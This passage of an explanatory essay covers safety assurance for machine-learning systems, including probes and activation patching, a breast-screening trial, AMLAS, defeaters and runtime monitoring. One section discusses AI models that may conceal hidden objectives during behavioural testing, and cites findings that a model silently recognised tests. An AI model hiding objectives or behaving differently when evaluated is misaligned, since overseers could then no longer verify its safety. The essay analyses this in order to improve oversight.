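The network may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by activation patching, in which they replace an internal value and see whether the output changes. Suppose two toy networks each calculate two values for a picture, where s is 1 if the picture contains a human shape and v is 1 if it contains a vest. Network 1 calculates s + 4v − 2, and network 2 calculates 4s − 2. Each reports a person if its result is above zero.

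The researchers take a picture of a worker in a vest and another of the same worker in an ordinary jacket. They run both pictures, then run the jacket picture again with the value of v copied from the vest picture:

| | Vest picture | Jacket picture | Jacket picture with v replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Network 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both networks calculate v, so a probe could read the vest perfectly from either one. Patching shows that only network 1 depends on v. The distinction between association and intervention therefore also applies to a network's own calculations.

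Real networks are much harder to study. Two internal values may each be enough to produce the output, so replacing only one of them changes nothing, just as repairing one of two broken parts may not prevent an accident. Replacing a value can also create a combination of values that no real picture would produce. And a result for one pair of pictures may not hold for others.

Even so, interventions can be far more informative than correlations, as Janizek and colleagues found in their audits of misleading features.

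Probes have also performed well on language models. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The probes detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest ones.

How useful such a probe is depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 1,000 deceptive ones. At the lower end of the range, the probe catches 950 of them, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. The probe would still save investigators a lot of work, but they could not treat an alarm as proof of deception.

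### Whether good behaviour can rule out a hidden objective

For the forklift, probes and patches could help engineers find a shortcut. Some researchers think internal evidence is necessary for general-purpose AI models because these models may behave differently during testing.

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They argue that such rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals it pursues without revealing them. The available evidence comes mostly from behavioural tests, which record how a model responds to chosen inputs. These tests can't distinguish a model that hides an objective throughout testing from one that has no such objective, because both produce the same record.

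Behavioural tests can provide strong evidence against a hidden objective if the model would conceal it imperfectly, but they are useless if the concealment would be perfect. Suppose evaluators start with a 10 percent probability that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass every test, the probability stays at 10 percent after any number of passes. If it would instead reveal the objective on 1 percent of tests, independently each time, it would have only a 4.9 percent chance of passing 300 tests, and a clean record would reduce the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.5 percent. However, evaluators don't know how good the concealment would be.

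Two models can also produce the same record without any concealment, as the vest detector and a detector of body shapes might. Engineers can tell them apart by editing out the vests, because they have thought of the possibility that a detector relies on vests. But if a model has a hidden objective, engineers may not know which situation would reveal it.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognise tests without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that helps with the reconstruction must contain information about the activations. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions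 indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its answers. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Recognising a test would make it easier for a model to hide an objective, although a model can recognise a test without hiding one.

One reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that aviation and medicine also rely on behavioural evidence, combined in a safety case. They accept such evidence for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. But they argue that hidden objectives are different, because engineers understand comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these operate. General-purpose models don't yet have comparable limits.

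Another reply is to restrict what the model can do, as the geofence does for the drone, so that the risk stays acceptable whatever the model's objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu consider this compatible with their proposal because it addresses a different question. If the restriction holds, the developer may not need to establish what the model's objectives are, which is a reason not to make every safety claim depend on the absence of hidden objectives.

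### How much the internal evidence can support

Seth and Sankarapu don't claim that looking inside models would close the gap today. They propose a trial in which a developer supports a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects the relevant requests with an AUC of at least 0.95;
- a patching experiment that identifies parts of the model whose removal makes it refuse much less often;
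- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

Independent evaluators would repeat the analysis on secure hardware. Seth and Sankarapu say that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible there for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching is still infeasible for models with 405 billion or more.

The trial would be useful, but it tests an easier claim than the one that motivates Seth and Sankarapu's paper. Researchers can fit a probe for requests about biological weapons because they can write and label examples, but they can't do this for an objective that nobody has thought of. A probe for one kind of deception may therefore miss another kind, much as engineers can't predict the effects of dust from a causal graph that omits it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence could also create false confidence, and call this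 the strongest objection to their proposal. They hope that agreement between the three methods will make it less likely. If the results aren't reproducible, they want regulators to narrow the claims that developers must support.

They also cite a contest in which teams searched for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the training data. That comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because access to the data may have made the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence. They gave automated investigators their text descriptions of activations and asked them to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These investigators did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the training data. But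 the descriptions were rewarded in training for helping to reconstruct the activations, not for being true, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong.

Researchers at two companies have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team reports that it has turned from reverse-engineering models to solving more immediate problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the models' text may miss problems. Another is the need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real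 systems.

According to Lindsey, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect their activations directly. These tools still need that work, but they can help people find problems and investigate incidents, where people can check each result in another way. On their own, they provide only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

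How strongly a failed search suggests that a model has no hidden objective depends on how often the search would find one that was there. If a tool found 90 percent of hidden objectives and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce an initial 10 percent probability that a model has one to 1.1 percent. Researchers can estimate the success rate by deliberately giving models hidden objectives and counting how many the tool finds. But they can't assume the same rate for objectives that arise unintentionally during training, which may look different inside the network.

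## What the safety argument must supply when causes are unknown

Engineers who have drawn causal graphs, staged tests in glare and examined a network's activations will still find errors they can't explain. Using the network safely may not require an explanation, since doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody fully understood.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still unsure why it works. Some medical ethicists conclude that people shouldn't demand more of a learned model than of a drug. They accept that explanations are valuable in fields such as structural engineering, where engineers know most of the relevant causes. Where causal knowledge is patchy, they would test each model carefully and restrict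 it to the tasks it has passed.

They also point out that plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial, the people who took them developed more lung cancer and had a higher death rate than those who did not. Choosing a less accurate model because people can explain it may also lead to more deaths if that model misses more tumours.

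Reviewing the debate, Blackman finds compelling arguments against unexplained models that act on their own, but not against every unexplained medical tool. This matters for version B of the forklift, because its brakes respond to the network without anyone checking the answer first. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate when they work with a model. That is a reason to want explanations, but people still have to test whether accuracy has improved.

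### A randomised trial in breast screening

A randomised trial provides causal knowledge. It measures P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when somebody intervenes to set X, but it doesn't show how X produces Y. The largest such trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

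Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

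The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. A programme can raise its detection rate by finding tumours that would never have caused harm, so interval cancers are a better sign of what it missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
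| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent above the control group's. It passed, with a rate ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That range includes an 18 percent increase in interval cancers as well as the 12 percent cut that AusDoc's headline attributes to the software. The trial is good evidence that the new procedure is not much worse, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

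*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that in an interim analysis of 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support increased the number of detected cancers by 29 percent and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. A health service could reasonably adopt the procedure on this evidence without knowing which patterns the network uses.

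### How a learned model differs from a drug

A pharmacy tablet has the same composition as the tablets in the trial, but a software company can change its model with an update. A later German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used version 1.7.3, and MASAI used 1.7.0. The manufacturer states that both versions have the same algorithm, and the detailed training data are proprietary, so outsiders have to take its word that the MASAI results apply to 1.7.3. A new trial for each version would be slow. MASAI's final results came out almost five years after the first women joined, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

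The patients can change too. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* tested models on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines and one screening population, where women were screened every 18 to 24 months. The researchers call for further validation elsewhere, because the kinds of cancer present at a screening depend on the time since the last one. Doctors face the same problem when they give a drug to patients unlike those in its trial, but they usually have some relevant biological knowledge, such as how the kidneys clear the drug. They often have no equivalent for a network.

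Rare harms are the hardest problem for the comparison. About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening, and about 82 of them had interval cancers. Suppose 1 percent of women have a feature that makes the network err and triples their rate of interval cancers. The trial would include about 530 such women, with 2.5 interval cancers instead of 0.8. Nobody would notice the difference in a total of 82. Drug trials have the same weakness, which is why regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug.

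The warehouse could randomly assign forklift versions A and B to different shifts and count near misses. This would show which version has fewer, without explaining why any of them happened. But 53,000 demands without a failure would support only a claim of about one failure in 18,000 demands, far from the target of one in a million. The argument from medicine therefore works best when the harms are common enough to count, the people are like those in the trial, and the version stays the same.

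### What has to replace the missing explanation

When causes are unknown, engineers lose two premises of the conventional argument. They can't trace every route to a hazard, and they may be unable to explain a failure after it occurs. A safety argument for version B has to make up for this with:

1. a claim limited to a particular harm, rate, set of conditions and version of the model;
2. grounds for thinking that the tests match operation;
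3. a search that would probably have found dangerous failures if there were any;
4. protection for people when the model makes an unexplained error;
5. a record of the reasons for doubt and the answers to them;
6. monitoring, with conditions for taking the system out of service;
7. a statement of what nobody understands.

No published method supplies all seven equally well. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is most detailed on the first two. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case.

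### A claim that someone can test

In the main example, a car has to recognise stop signs. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many pictures the camera takes of each one and how far away the car must start to brake. From this, they require the detector to find the stop sign in 95 percent of the pictures taken within 80 metres of it. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1 percent of pictures and errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres.

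Engineers need to be careful about pooling those pictures across all signs, because a network could reach 95 percent while missing one sign in 20 in every picture of that sign, and the car would drive through those junctions. Missing 5 percent of the pictures of each sign would be almost harmless, because the car would have many other chances to see it.

A claim also has to be about harm, which is different from doing the task well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to get into the correct lane for a turn. The related safety requirement is that the car must not cross into a lane if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve hard. A car could reach the right lane every time and still cause crashes. Similarly, Version B could identify every person correctly and still injure someone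 by braking so hard that its load falls.

### Whether the tests match operation

Under AMLAS, the data must be relevant to the place where the system will work, complete enough to cover the conditions there, balanced between the classes of interest, and accurately labelled. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, covers similar topics, including data, testing, measures during operation and the assurance argument. It leaves manufacturers to justify how low the failure rate has to be.

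Paterson and colleagues list six conditions that might affect the stop-sign detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each has three or four levels, giving 1,728 combinations. To support a failure rate below 1 in 100 in every combination, engineers would need about 300 failure-free trials for each, or more than half a million in total. They can reduce the number of trials by arguing that some combinations never occur or that some conditions don't affect each other, but they need evidence for those claims. The list comes from discussions with experts, so it may omit a condition that no expert has noticed.

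So it is important to know how good the search for failures is. As with hidden objectives, engineers could plant weaknesses and count how many the searchers find. For instance, they could train a copy of version B without any pictures of people on ladders.

### Protection that does not depend on the explanation

AMLAS assures the learned component, and it assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for it by analysing the whole system. Any guard therefore has to come from that wider analysis. Version B's network could have a complete AMLAS safety case even if the truck had no protection when the network was wrong.

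The protection in MASAI came from having at least one radiologist read every mammogram. But even an experienced radiologist isn't a fully independent check on the software. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* found that an earlier version of the same software tended to miss the same tumours as radiologists. The study was fairly small, and the radiologists may have seen the software's results before making their own assessments, so it is poor evidence of how often both miss a tumour. It is still a reason to measure shared errors instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

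### Recording reasons for doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety argument. Someone who objects that a neural network might fail has given the engineers little to work on, but someone who objects that all the test pictures come from summer has given them something to check. Defeaters have a central place in Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Suppose version B's engineers claim that the network misses at most one person in 1,000:

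| Defeater | Answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators mislabelled some pictures | A second team relabelled a sample and found few mistakes | None, but the estimate is less certain |
| Everyone in the tests wore a vest | Engineers repeated the tests with people in ordinary clothes | None |
| The tests took place in summer, so nobody wore a thick coat | None yet | The claim covers only April to September |
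| The same 40 workers appear again and again | The team added visitors and workers from other sites | The engineers count repeated encounters only once |

The third row shows how an unanswered defeater can still be useful. The engineers can use the trucks in June without proving that coats are harmless, but they have to stop relying on the claim in October.

Deciding how much confidence the answers should give is harder. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe a method that counts them, so a claim with five defeaters, three of them eliminated, has a confidence of 3/5. They warn that this does not mean 60 percent. The count is also easy to inflate, since a team could add five trivial defeaters, eliminate them all and reach 8/10 without dealing with the two serious ones that remain.

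### Putting a number on doubt

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) calculates how doubts about the evidence affect a model's estimated performance. Suppose a model must pass at least 98 percent of its tests and passes 39,800 of 40,000, or 99.5 percent. By ordinary statistics, the 95 percent interval is about 99.4 to 99.6 percent, well above the target. But some labels may be wrong, and the tests may not represent operating conditions.

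The method uses subjective logic, which divides confidence in a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r passes and s failures, they are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

For the 40,000 tests, this gives a belief of 0.99495, a disbelief of 0.0050 and an uncertainty of 0.00005. The engineers then discount the result by multiplying belief and disbelief by their trust in the tests and assigning the remainder to uncertainty. The estimated pass rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

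Suppose the engineers trust the labels at 0.99 and the tests' resemblance to operation at 0.995. The combined trust is 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985. Belief falls to 0.980 and uncertainty rises to 0.015, so the estimate is 0.980 + 0.0075, or 98.76 percent, which is still above the target. But the lower end of its 95 percent interval is now about 96.3 percent, so the engineers can no longer be confident that the model meets the requirement.

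The interval widens so much because doubts of 1 percent and half a percent make the 40,000 tests only as informative as about 131, the number for which the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.015. Checking the labels would help, but testing the model another 40,000 times on the same kind of data would hardly narrow the interval.

This may be too severe. If a trust of 0.985 meant that 1.5 percent of the test results were worthless, the pass rate would be at worst 98.0 percent, which would just meet the target. The method instead applies the doubt to the test set as a whole. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to check how well such distributions capture the real uncertainty. Someone also has to choose the trust values, and there may be no good way to justify 0.995 rather than 0.95.

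Herd and Burton's own experiment used a smaller sample, in which their network recognised 470 of 480 pictures of construction signs, about 98 percent. Allowing for the sample size gave a cautious estimate of 95.6 percent, and allowing for errors in the network's confidence scores lowered it to 94 percent. The calculation is more useful for showing which source of uncertainty matters most than for its exact result. Burton and Herd likewise argue in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that a robust argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as numbers.

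### Monitoring and withdrawal

A safety argument that holds on the first day may fail later, when the lighting, the workers or the software changes. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes each indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count events such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as a rise in uncertain detections, can warn of danger before anyone is hurt.

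Version B's radar makes a leading indicator possible. If the network misses at most one person in 1,000 and the trucks meet 1,000 demands a day, the radar should catch the network missing someone about once a day at most. The warehouse could take the trucks out of service after six misses in a day. If misses averaged one a day, chance alone would produce a day with six or more only about once in four and a half years. Such a day would therefore probably mean that something had changed, and the operator could stop the trucks before finding out what.

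Herd and Heinemann go further and update the confidence in a claim while the system runs. In their simulation, a car has to detect traffic cones, and its detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66 percent) in earlier tests. By simple counting, one more miss would lower this only to 95.62 percent, too small a drop to serve as a warning. They therefore chose a rule that raises confidence gradually while there are no violations and cuts it immediately after one. The rule is deliberately cautious, so the resulting number is closer to a warning signal than to a probability.

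The simulator has the position of every cone, so it can count each one the detector misses. A real vehicle doesn't have this information. The forklift's indicator depends on the radar detecting people the network missed, so it records nothing when both miss the same person. Reviewers would have to watch a large sample of the recordings to find those cases, because they should be extremely rare.

The safety argument must also specify what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. UL 4600 connects each indicator to a claim, so the operator can see which part of the argument has failed. The safety case for a particular system still has to state who can stop the system, how quickly, and what evidence is needed to restart it.

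### Understanding as part of the case

Even a complete safety case does little good if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that safety cases risk becoming a paperwork exercise, and that AI tools could make this worse by generating plausible arguments faster than people can examine them. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

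Bloomfield wants reviewers to be able to assess understanding. An Understanding Basis would explain why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person involved would explain what they understand about the system, the evidence and the remaining doubts. Reviewers could test these statements by showing people a plausible argument with a hidden flaw, asking them to retell a formal argument as a story, or asking them to defend an argument without their automated tools.

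The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose work Bloomfield draws on, argues that understanding often depends on simplifications that are not literally true but are "true enough" for their purpose. For example, assuming that two brake channels fail independently is useful if shared causes of failure are rare enough, but dangerous if a bad batch of brake fluid can disable both. The person who signs the safety case should know which situation applies.

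For version B, a reviewer might ask the warehouse manager which failures the radar can't catch, or what "95 percent confidence" means. A manager who answers that the trucks have a 95 percent probability of meeting the target has misunderstood the evidence. These questions could prevent a bad decision without anyone learning more about the network. But a manager could answer every question correctly and still approve a truck that fails, since understanding an argument doesn't reveal a condition it omits.

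Bloomfield describes the proposal as preliminary, and trials are a next step. The proposal addresses a gap in Assurance 2.0, which has no well-developed way for people to demonstrate their understanding. It could also give the seventh item on the list a place in the safety case. For version B, the statement might record that nobody knows which cues the network uses to recognise people on ladders, or why it misses some people whose clothes don't match the background.

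### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The claim is especially hard to limit for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody could assess the overall risk of such a model without a defined operating domain, because it has too many possible uses. A developer could define a domain for one application, such as summarising patients' notes at one hospital, and assess the model's risk within it. AMLAS would offer limited help, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers.

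Lee and colleagues offer templates for these systems. They distinguish between claims about what a model does, what constraints prevent it from doing, and what it can do. For example, a capability claim might be that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If true, this limits the harm whatever the model tries to do. But developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and the abilities can change with a new prompt, further training or access to tools. A failed attempt to elicit an ability is convincing evidence that the model lacks it only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

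There may also be no right answer to compare the system's output with. Lee and colleagues give the example of a government system that evaluates companies' bids for public contracts. Developers can argue that the system is no worse than the human evaluators it assists. But if the two agree on 90 percent of bids, nobody knows which was right about the rest, and they may both be wrong about some of the bids they agree on. MASAI had a better comparison, because patients' later diagnoses revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

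A comparison also has the weaknesses of its baseline. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing human or automated systems were often never formally certified. Showing that a new system is "no worse than before" may be enough to justify replacing a process that people already accept, but it doesn't show that the old process was safe.

### A safety case for the camera forklift

Suppose version B stops if either the network or the radar reports a person. The warehouse wants to claim that:

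*In the open aisles of this warehouse, from April to September, with the lights on and at no more than 2 metres a second, a truck with version 4 of the network fails to stop for a person in its path on at most one demand in a million.*

The term "open aisles" excludes places where steel racking can hide a person from both sensors. The table lists the supporting claims and what each depends on. The test results are invented, and the controller and brake figures come from version A's fault tree.

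| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The truck stops in time once either sensor reports a person | Physics of braking, brake tests and review of the program | Causes |
| The controller fails at most 0.1 times per million demands, and both brake channels together at most 0.25 times | Fault tree and failure records | Causes for the routes to failure, statistics for the rates |
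| The network misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 12 misses in 20,000 demands that a separate team reviewed | Statistics |
| The radar fails on at most 0.6 in 1,000 of the demands on which the network fails | 5,000 staged trials in glare and with camouflaging clothes, without a radar failure | Causes for choosing the trials, statistics for the rate |
| Conditions stay like those in the tests | Monitors for light and speed, access rules and a locked software version | Causes for the known conditions, assumption for the rest |
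| No unlisted condition defeats both sensors | Discussions with workers and a search that found most planted weaknesses | Assumption |

The first five rows give a total that just meets the target:

(0.001 × 0.0006) + 0.0000001 + 0.00000025 = 0.95 failures per million demands

The two sensor figures are upper bounds, each with 95 percent confidence, so the engineers can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold, but they can't claim more than 90 percent confidence in the total. The radar still provides protection when the network misses a person, and the truck goes out of service after six network misses in a day or a single failure to stop. The safety case also records the open defeater about winter coats and that nobody knows why the network misses some people.

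The last row of the table is the weakest. The total leaves room for only 0.05 more failures per million demands, so a condition that defeats both sensors once in 20 million demands would use up the margin. To rule out such a condition by testing alone, the engineers would need about 60 million demands without a failure, which would take 164 years. More pictures for the network wouldn't help, nor would a more accurate estimate of how often it fails on its own.

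The warehouse could depend less on this assumption by fitting the truck with a contact bumper, which would stop the truck when it touched someone, even if the sensors had missed them. But the truck would then have to travel slowly, and the warehouse would lose much of the speed it had wanted from the camera.
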